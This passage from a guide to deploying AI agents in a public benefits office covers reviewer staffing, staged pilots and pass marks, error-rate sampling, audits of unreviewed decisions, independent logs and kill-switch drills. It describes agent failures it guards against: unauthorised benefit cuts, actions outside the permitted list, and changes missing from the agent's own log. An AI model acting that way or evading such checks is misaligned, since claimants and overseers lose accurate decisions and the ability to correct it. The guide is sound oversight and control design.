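Six officers have 660 hours a month, enough for 1,980 files, so 20 files would be left over each month. The office would have trouble even with slightly fewer files, because they don't arrive evenly and officers can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. The table uses a standard queueing model, in which files arrive at random, review times vary widely around 20 minutes and any free officer takes the next file.

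| Files a month | Share of the six officers' time | Average number of files waiting | Average wait, in review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,584 | 80% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1,782 | 90% | 7 | 0.4 |
| 1,881 | 95% | 16 | 1.0 |
| 1,960 | 99% | 96 | 5.4 |
| 2,000 | 101% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Between the second row and the fourth, the work rises by 10% but the queue becomes about 14 times as long. Real queues will often be longer than these averages, because claims bunch together when rents go up or a local employer closes. Absences matter even more. If one of the six officers is away for a month, the other five have 550 hours, and about 350 of the 2,000 files go unreviewed. Eight officers would be safer, since they would be busy 76% of the time and could keep up with one away.

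The manager could instead cut each review to five minutes. The 2,000 files would then take 167 hours, which two officers could manage. But an officer can't read a payslip, compare it with the register and phone an employer in five minutes, so she will probably check that the file looks complete and approve it.

At the earlier figure of £20 for a 20-minute review, the shorter reviews save £30,000 a month. Missing 75 more ordinary errors a month at £400 each, or about one in every 27 files, would cancel that saving. So would missing about eight more wrong cuts at £4,000 each. The office won't know how many more errors the shorter reviews would miss until it tests them.

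A 20% hand-over rate is also optimistic for this office, because its limits let the agent settle only about 3,000 of the 10,000 cases alone. Reviewing the other 7,000 for 20 minutes each would take 2,333 hours, or 22 officers. The original six could review them all at five minutes each, which makes shorter reviews very tempting. The office should work out how many officers it needs before it promises that a human will decide every cut. If it can't afford them, it should say openly which cuts will get a shorter check and test whether that check finds errors.

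Staffing plans also have to count supervision as work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) is an exploratory study of software developers. Most of them found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload fell, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The study recommends that managers treat supervision as part of the job and leave enough time for it.

### When citizens have agents too

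These calculations assume that the number of cases stays the same. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argues that it will rise. Slow and confusing procedures discourage many people from claiming what they are entitled to, and agents can work through those procedures for them. Loosemore asked his agent whether his home was in a fair council tax band. It immediately told him that the band was higher than his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, but he believes it could have gathered the evidence, written an appeal and submitted it for about 12p.

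He calls the result "agentic flooding", a term he credits to Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin. His main figure is a rise of more than 60% in benefit appeals to the UK's Department for Work and Pensions since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared.

This rise doesn't show that AI caused the additional appeals. By Loosemore's account, it came before agents arrived at the end of 2025, so any AI effect would have come from simpler tools that help people write letters. More people may also have claimed benefits, the department may have refused more of them, or appeals may have been unusually low in 2022 after the pandemic. A better test would be to ask appellants whether they had used AI, and to compare benefits that have specialised tools with those that don't.

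The office should still plan for the possibility, because even a small increase matters when its officers are already busy. If the files needing review rose by 60%, from 2,000 to 3,200 a month, reviewing them would take 1,067 hours a month, and the office would need ten officers instead of six or seven. This assumes 20 minutes per file, and appeals would probably take longer.

Loosemore advises against making the procedure harder in order to keep agents out, since that would start an arms race with citizens. He also accepts that much of the new demand will be legitimate. A claimant who finally gets what she is legally entitled to is a success for the service, even though she adds to its queue. He suggests clarifying the rules instead. Here, if the benefit rules specified exactly how many nights a child must spend at home, claimants' agents would have less to argue about and the office's agent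 would have fewer cases to hand over to a human.

### The dispute among US officials

In May 2026, US officials disagreed publicly about whether humans should stay in the loop when agencies use AI. Ankur Saini, a technology leader at the Department of Transportation, said that for the most ambitious uses he saw no option but to take them out, because "your human will always be your limiting factor". FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports the numbers behind his argument. The federal trucking regulator handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and believes that many fraudulent carriers escape inspection. Agents could speed up inspections by asking carriers for documents and doing other low-risk tasks.

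Melody Bell, who runs an environmental management centre at the Department of Energy, said at the same conference that her side would always keep people involved. FedScoop doesn't report her reasons. Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that runs Medicare, said the agency's work was too complex for AI to replace people. Officials at the FBI and the immigration enforcement agency have also been hesitant about agents, and several technology leaders in government want more transparency first.

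The two sides were partly answering different questions. Saini addressed whether a person must control each action, while Swygert addressed whether AI would replace staff altogether. An agency could let an agent request documents without approval and still employ every inspector it has now. Saini accepts that government must explain and justify its decisions, and he proposes handing only "benign" decisions to agents.

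He is right about capacity, as the benefits office's queue shows, but it is hard to decide what counts as benign. Asking a carrier for an insurance certificate does little harm if an inspector reads the reply, but it becomes dangerous if the system automatically suspends any carrier that doesn't answer in time, much as Michigan's MiDAS treated silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. An office that removes people from a routine step therefore has to check what happens automatically afterwards.

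Swygert's argument also has a gap. Complexity is a good reason to keep people involved, but hurried reviewers are most likely to miss something when the work is complex. Human review doesn't help much unless the agency gives reviewers enough time and a real chance to disagree.

### What helps, and how good the evidence is

An official needs the authority to overrule the agent without a manager's permission, and overruling should take no more effort than agreeing. If the form requires a written reason only when she disagrees, the fastest way to clear the queue is to agree. Green's review and the Polish case are fairly strong evidence that a formal right to overrule isn't enough by itself. There is much less evidence that making overruling easier improves decisions, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment used their freedom partly to follow their own biases. In follow-up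 interviews, they asked for guidance on when to overrule. The benefits office could provide specific rules such as "overrule if the payslip is newer than the register entry", which is more useful than "overrule if the award seems wrong".

Officials also need enough time for each review, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Green, a professor at the Ford School, told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). Anthropic's testers missed more as their sessions went on, although the company doesn't say whether a break would have helped. None of these studies compared a five-minute review with a 20-minute one. The office could run that comparison by randomly assigning past files with known errors to the two review times.

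Seeded test cases would give the office its most direct measure of whether review works. The office would add invented files with known errors to the normal queue and count how many the officers catch. Airports test security staff in a similar way by showing them false images of weapons. Officers should know that the office does this but not which files are invented, and the software must stop any seeded award from reaching a real claimant. If officers catch 40 out of 50 errors, the true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The 50 files take about 17 hours to review. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that this method can expose weak review, but it didn't test whether seeding makes reviewers more careful. Green argues that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they rely on it, and this test could supply that evidence.

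The office should track how often officers overrule the agent and compare that with how often the agent is wrong. An overrule rate of 1% is worrying if the agent is wrong in 6% of the files, but fine if it is wrong in 1%. A second officer can estimate the error rate by deciding a random sample of files again without seeing the first decision. The office should also compare overrule rates between groups of claimants, because officers might correct the agent's mistakes for people they sympathise with but not for others. The Joint Research Centre's results give good reason to check for this. No study here shows that tracking improves decisions unless someone acts on the figures.

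The evidence on loss of skill is the weakest for this kind of work. Pilots and doctors can lose abilities that they leave to machines, and a benefits officer who only approves calculations may forget how to do them, but that is an inference from very different jobs. A sensible precaution is for each officer to decide ten cases a month from the original documents before seeing the agent's answer. For six officers, at 40 minutes a case, this takes 40 hours a month, or more than a third of one officer's review time. Comparing the officers' answers with the agent's will also reveal disagreements that the agent's figure hasn't influenced.

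## Piloting, measuring, and deciding whether to expand or stop

The benefits office now has limits for its agent, rules for handing over cases and a staffing plan, but it still doesn't know how often the agent will get an award wrong. The supplier will probably offer as evidence a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. A good score is useful to the office only if the tasks resemble its own work.

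### What published benchmarks leave out

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used theories of public administration to work out what a benchmark needs in order to guide a public body. They then searched more than 1,300 papers and found 518 that introduced a benchmark for agents.

| Criterion | What the benchmark must do | Share that did it |
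|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Test connected steps, where later ones depend on earlier ones | 22.6% |
| Realistic | Use real work and realistic data | 59.5% |
| Specific to the public sector | Test work that public bodies do, or that faces the same legal and procedural demands | 2.1% |
| Cost | Report what the agent costs to run | 20.7% |
| Fairness | Report whether results differ between groups of people | 1.9% |

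None of the 518 benchmarks met all five criteria. Ninety-four tested a connected process with realistic tasks, and only eight of these involved public-sector work. Their subjects include court cases, climate finance and logistics, which have little in common with recalculating a benefit.

The percentages are approximate because a language model did most of the labelling. The researchers labelled 54 papers by hand to check the model's labels, and found poor agreement on whether a benchmark was process-based. The model accepted 27% of the sample on that criterion and the researchers only 9%, so the true share is probably below 22.6%. The model was stricter than the researchers about public-sector work, so the review may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding is less likely to be wrong, because only one of the 518 reported both cost and fairness.

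Rystrøm and colleagues also want the tasks to cover a whole process in realistic proportions. They note that studies of the Dutch benefits affair and Michigan's MiDAS often attribute the failures to too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. A test for the benefits office should therefore include matching a report to the right file and sending the letter, as well as calculating the award. Newer benchmarks such as *MÖVE* (2026), which covers language models in the German public sector, may be closer to an office's work, but the office should check them against the same five criteria.

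Even a relevant benchmark can be misleading. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 12 benchmarks for agents that analyse satellite images and maps, for example after a flood. Only one benchmark repeated its runs, and only three included questions that the agent couldn't answer from the data. On one benchmark, GPT-4o had a tool accuracy of 67.7% per step but answered only 9.8% of the questions about optical images correctly. On another, the model that solved the most answerable tasks was the worst at rejecting impossible ones. Many of these models are now old, and the exact figures won't apply to benefits. The office should still score the final award instead of the individual steps, and include cases that the agent should hand over to a human.

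### Four stages and their pass marks

Angelidis and colleagues propose giving an agent more autonomy in stages. The agent starts with benchmark tasks, then replays past emergencies, runs unseen during live ones, works under supervision, and finally handles low-risk tasks alone. It moves up a stage only after passing a test, and moves back down if it later fails. They leave each user to set the pass marks. The proposal is also untested in their field, where they knew of no published study that had replayed past emergencies or run an agent unseen during live ones.

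The benefits office can use the last four stages. The illustrative pass marks below apply if the office accepts an error rate of up to 2% on small increases. If each error costs £400, a 2% error rate costs an average of £8 per case, compared with £20 for a review.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the office measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Decide closed cases again, with no effect | Wrong awards, missed hand-overs and consistency between runs | At most 6 wrong awards in 600, at most 8 missed hand-overs in 300 cases that need one, and the same award in all five runs for 98% of cases |
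| 2. Shadow running | Decide new cases beside officials, with no effect | Wrong awards and the number of hand-overs | At most 6 wrong awards in 600, and no more hand-overs than officers can review |
| 3. Live use with approval | Propose awards that an officer must approve | Wrong proposals and the officers' ability to catch errors | At most 6 wrong proposals in 600, and officers catch at least 45 of 50 seeded errors |
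| 4. Live use within limits | Put confirmed increases of up to £100 a month into effect | Wrong awards in a random audit, complaints and appeals | At most 6 wrong awards in 600 over three months, and no more complaints or appeals than in similar cases that officials decide |

For the replay, the office removes the official's decision and notes from each closed file so that the agent can't copy the answer. The agent gets only the evidence available and the benefit rates in force on the day of the original decision. When its award differs from the official's, a second officer works out which was right. If officials err in 3% of cases, about 18 of 600 past awards will be wrong. Without this check, an agent that got all 600 right would appear to have made about 18 mistakes. The second officer should also re-examine some cases where the two awards agree, because the agent may have made the same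 mistake as the official.

Repeated runs matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Angelidis and colleagues recommend measuring pass^k, the probability that *k* independent runs are all correct. If an agent gets a case right in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that is right in nine runs out of ten has an estimated chance of only 50% (126 ÷ 252) of being right five times in a row.

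Shadow running exposes the agent to problems that tidy old files don't contain, such as a register that goes offline or a photograph of a crumpled payslip. The World Economic Forum warns that a pilot on cleaned-up data in a controlled environment won't reveal the difficulties of real use. The agent needs to read the live registers at this stage, but it must not be able to write to them or contact anyone. The office therefore won't find out whether claimants understand the agent's questions until the third stage.

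For supervised work, Angelidis and colleagues measure how often reviewers reject the agent's output. A low rejection rate can also mean that reviewers are inattentive, so the third stage adds deliberate errors for officers to catch and has a second officer check the 600 proposals blind. If officers catch 45 of the 50 deliberate errors, their true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

In the fourth stage, the agent could begin by deciding a tenth of the eligible cases, chosen at random, while officials continue to decide the rest. The office can then compare complaints, appeals and waiting times between two groups that differ only in whether the agent or an official made the decision. If the office gave the agent the easiest tenth instead, the agent would look better than it is.

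### How many cases are enough

If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, the office needs a sample with no mistakes that is large enough to bring this chance below 5%. For an error rate of 0.5%, 600 cases are enough, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 4.9%.

The office needs about 600 error-free cases to rule out an error rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the agent could make 15 mistakes a month in 3,000 small increases. If the office finds any errors, it needs a larger sample.

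| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 2% | 150 | 235 | 315 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |

Requiring a perfect result would reject good agents. An agent that errs in one case out of 500 has only a 30% chance of completing 600 cases without a mistake. The pilot's limit of six errors in 600 cases works better for small expansions. An agent with a 2% error rate would pass less than 5% of the time, while one with a 0.5% rate would pass about 97% of the time.

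The result applies only to the kinds of cases in the sample. If 5% of claimants have irregular earnings, a random sample of 600 contains about 30 of them, and 30 correct awards only rule out an error rate above roughly 10% for those claimants. Comparing groups takes even more cases. If the agent errs in 2% of awards for one group and 4% for another, the office would need about 1,100 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The office should run these checks during the replay, when it can draw extra files from the archive without putting anyone's income at risk.

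A sample also goes out of date, because the calculation holds only if future cases and the agent resemble those in the test. The office should therefore repeat the replay whenever the supplier changes the model, the benefit rules change, or the agent gets a new source of data.

### Auditing the cases that no official sees

Once the agent acts alone, complaints will reveal only some of its errors. At a 2% error rate, 3,000 small increases a month contain 60 mistakes that no official has seen. If the office later let the agent decide 8,000 of its 10,000 cases alone, the same rate would produce 160 unseen mistakes a month.

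To measure the agent's errors, the office has to check a random sample of the cases that the agent didn't hand over to a human. Checking only complaints or large payments would miss ordinary errors, and checking only escalated files wouldn't show how the agent handled the rest. Auditing 200 cases a month takes about 67 hours and costs £4,000, at £20 a review. Three months of audits provide the 600 cases the pass mark requires.

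The office also needs an alarm for sudden changes, which could go off when, for example, one month's audit finds four or more wrong awards. If the agent's usual error rate is 0.5%, this alarm will go off by chance in about 2% of months. If a faulty update pushes the rate to 5%, it will go off in about 99% of months. A rise to 2% will set it off in only 57% of months, so the office needs the three-month total as well.

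The audit estimates how many errors there are but finds only a few of them. With 60 mistakes in 3,000 awards, a sample of 200 will contain about four. When an auditor finds one, the office should look for its cause and then search the other awards for the same problem. If the agent misread the date on one employer's payslips, for example, the office can recheck the awards of everyone who works there.

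### What the numbers from real deployments measure

Reports on government agents seldom give an error rate. Several publish numbers that look like success rates but measure something else.

Ukraine's Diia.AI had more than 290,000 users and had issued over 7,000 income certificates when the World Economic Forum described it in April 2026. These figures measure interest and output, but they don't give a failure rate, because most users may have wanted something other than a certificate. An office would need to know how many people asked for a certificate, how many received one and how many certificates were wrong. There is better evidence that Ukraine was cautious, since it launched the assistant on the web portal before extending it to an app with more than 24 million users, and tested it against deliberate attacks.

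The United Arab Emirates' HR agent serves more than 50,000 federal employees and resolves over 80% of their inquiries about HR law and policy by itself, according to the same report. The government started with frequent requests for information because they carried little risk of a wrong ruling. That was sensible, but it means the 80% figure is little evidence of how the agent would handle a disputed dismissal. The figure also depends on what counts as resolved, since an employee who gets a confident but wrong answer about parental leave may close the chat satisfied.

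*The new era of public sector service is about building trust* (Collins, 2026) reports that Bobbi, an assistant for three UK police forces, resolved 82% of queries in its first week without escalation to a human officer. Kendall Collins runs Salesforce's government cloud business, and Bobbi runs on Salesforce software. If 820 of 1,000 queries ended without an officer, but 40 of those people received a wrong answer and another 80 gave up, the assistant would have helped only 700, and the published figure would still be 82%. The supplier could also raise the figure by making it harder to reach an officer. One week is too short to show whether people came back with the same problem.

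Germany's Federal Employment Agency piloted an agent that turns requests for software changes into tickets, which are structured work orders for programmers. The World Economic Forum estimates that the agent could save the team involved about 150 hours a month. The estimate is based on 20 tickets a day at 20 minutes each, which comes to about 147 hours over 22 working days. It assumes that the agent saves all the time people spend on a ticket. If someone needs five minutes to check each one, the saving falls to 110 hours.

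PYMNTS credits Virginia, which had AI agents read through its regulations, with reducing the time a permit takes by almost four-fifths and identifying savings of over $1.4 billion a year. These figures don't show that an agent can decide permit applications. An agent that finds unnecessary rules can be very useful, but most of the benefit may come from the officials who then remove those rules.

Counts of government AI projects are a poor measure of their quality. In 2025, 41 US agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The agencies report these uses themselves and don't all do it the same way. Some entries have no unique identifier, which makes it hard to tell whether a project survived from one year to the next.

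An outside evaluator could fill many of these gaps fairly cheaply. For the HR agent, specialists could take a random sample of closed inquiries, answer each one without seeing the agent's reply, and then count how many of the agent's replies were wrong. The benefits office should commission a similar check before it publishes any success rate, and should publish the number of hand-overs and wrong awards alongside that rate.

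### Who watches the agent after launch

Public bodies often supervise technology through approvals at separate points in time, which don't suit an agent that acts thousands of times a month. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. Specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could veto a project, but usually became involved only when something changed, such as the start of a new phase or the use of new data. They generally didn't oversee the project after approving it. Some project teams expected resistance and scaled back their plans before showing them to these units.

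Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the department using the agent must do much of the continuous oversight, with some central control. Officials who had worked in mixed teams of project staff and compliance specialists reported more success than those who passed projects back and forth. The evidence is limited, since all six officials had taken a course the first author coordinated. But the argument for continuous oversight also applies to the four-stage pilot, because meeting a pass mark is itself a one-off approval, and an agent that passes can still fail later.

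In the benefits office, the officers who handle hand-overs could monitor the agent daily, since they are most likely to notice a strange award. Schmitz and colleagues found that officials often find such extra duties a burden, so the staffing plan has to allow for them. A separate audit team should do the monthly check, because the officers may get used to the agent's mistakes. Officers need a display that shows which awards changed and why, in the terms of the benefit rules, while engineers need one that shows failed database queries and running costs.

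Both groups depend on accurate records. Collins argues that agents can make government more transparent by producing a "perfect audit log" of every rule and action. A log written by the agent or kept by its supplier isn't enough, because a fault that causes a wrong action could also leave that action out of the log. The award database, the registers and the mail system should each record what the agent read, changed or sent. The office should hold these records and prevent the agent and the supplier from editing them.

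Software can compare the database's records with the agent's log every night. A change that appears in the database but not in the log could mean that the log is faulty or that someone else has used the agent's login. Each record should also include the versions of the model and the benefit rules, so that the office can later find every award made using a faulty version. Older systems may not record everything the agent does, so the office should keep requiring human approval for any step it can't observe.

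### Stopping the agent

Only 29% of US federal agencies have a documented "kill switch" procedure for shutting an agent down, according to a survey that the research firm Market Connections conducted for the software company ServiceNow (ServiceNow, 2026). The survey covered more than 200 technology executives in civilian and defence agencies (IBM Center for The Business of Government, *Weekly Roundup*, 2026). Many more agencies had escalation policies (84%) and a process for reviewing incidents (78%), but only 44% had liability clauses in their contracts with AI suppliers (GovExec, 2026).

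These percentages call for caution. ServiceNow sells the kind of single oversight platform it recommends. MeriTalk reports on a different survey, of 100 federal IT decision-makers, in which 94% considered their organisations prepared on security and oversight but only 35% had defined rules for human review or escalation, far below the 84% in the ServiceNow survey. The questions and respondents differed, and an executive may count a general policy that an officer couldn't apply to a real case. The low figure for shutdown procedures is still plausible, since ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey* reports that 22% of respondents in a third survey said their organisations hadn't settled who is accountable when an agent causes a security incident.

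Banks have the same problem. An expert quoted in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* says that a shutdown procedure must specify who has the authority to stop the system, what triggers the stop, what replaces the system and who informs the regulator and customers. The benefits office could answer these questions as follows:

- **Authority:** any officer on duty may pause the agent, but only the person accountable for it may restart it.
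- **Trigger:** the agent must stop if it cuts an award without approval, takes an action outside its permitted list or makes a change that is missing from its log.
- **Replacement:** existing payments continue, and officers take over the open cases, starting with claimants who are due an increase.
- **Notice:** the team manager tells claimants about delays, and the data protection officer decides whether the regulator must know.

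The third answer requires the most staff time. If the agent stops for a month, officers have to decide another 3,000 cases, which takes 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. That is about nine officers' review time, more than the office will have to spare. It could borrow staff from other teams or temporarily pay any increase that a simple rule can confirm, but it has to arrange either option in advance. Otherwise, managers will hesitate to stop a faulty agent because the queue seems worse than the fault.

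The same expert says that a kill switch doesn't count as a control until someone has tested it in production. The office could pause the agent without warning on an ordinary working day, measure how long the agent takes to lose access, and list the cases it left unfinished, such as any where it may have raised an award but not sent the letter. The drill should also include the restart, because an agent that resumes from an old list could process the same increase twice.

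### Widening, narrowing and ending the agent's authority

The office should write down the conditions for expanding or stopping the pilot before it begins. Once the office has spent a year and a large budget on an agent, it will find it easier to justify continuing.

| Decision | Conditions | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Six months within the pass marks, no unexplained difference between groups, officers keeping up with hand-overs, and a legal basis for the new authority | The office changes one limit and tests the newly included cases from the replay onwards |
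| Narrow | Four or more wrong awards in a month's audit, or repeated errors in one type of case | Officials approve the affected cases until the office finds the cause and the agent passes the replay again |
| End | The same fault returns after a repair, the agent costs more than it saves, or the supplier won't provide records or allow tests | The office revokes all access and rechecks the agent's past awards |

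An agent's good results in one type of case don't justify giving it authority over another. Six months of accurate increases below £100 show little about how it would handle larger increases, which may involve back-payments or a new household member. Before raising the limit to £150, the office should test the agent on cases between £100 and £150. It should change only one limit at a time, because if it raised the amount and admitted self-employed claimants together, it might not know which change had caused new errors.

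Angelidis and colleagues would withdraw an agent's independence after any drift (gradual change) in its performance. This is safe but hard to apply literally, because the number of errors in a small audit varies by chance. An alarm at four errors gives the office a definite rule. Some events, such as a single unauthorised cut, should stop the agent at once, regardless of the error count.

The office should check the cost condition by subtracting all the agent's costs from what it saves. Settling 3,000 cases a month without human review saves £60,000, at £20 per review. At a 2% error rate, the agent's 60 mistakes cost £24,000 and the audit costs £4,000, which leaves £32,000 to pay the supplier and run the system. At a 5% error rate, the mistakes alone cost £60,000, which cancels the saving. During the pilot, the office should replace these figures with measured ones and add the cost of the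 officials' own errors, which this calculation leaves out.

Someone other than the project's manager should decide whether to expand or stop it, especially where a government judges its managers by how quickly they adopt AI. To make stopping practical, the contract should let the office leave without a large penalty, keep all its records and get the supplier's help investigating past errors.

Ending the agent's authority doesn't correct the awards it has already made. After six months at 3,000 cases a month and a 2% error rate, about 360 of 18,000 awards would be wrong. Audits of 1,200 of those awards would have found only about 24 of the errors. Rechecking the other 16,800 would take 5,600 hours, or more than eight months of review time for six officers. If the records show which documents and model version the agent used for each award, the office may be able to recheck only the cases that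 share a known fault.
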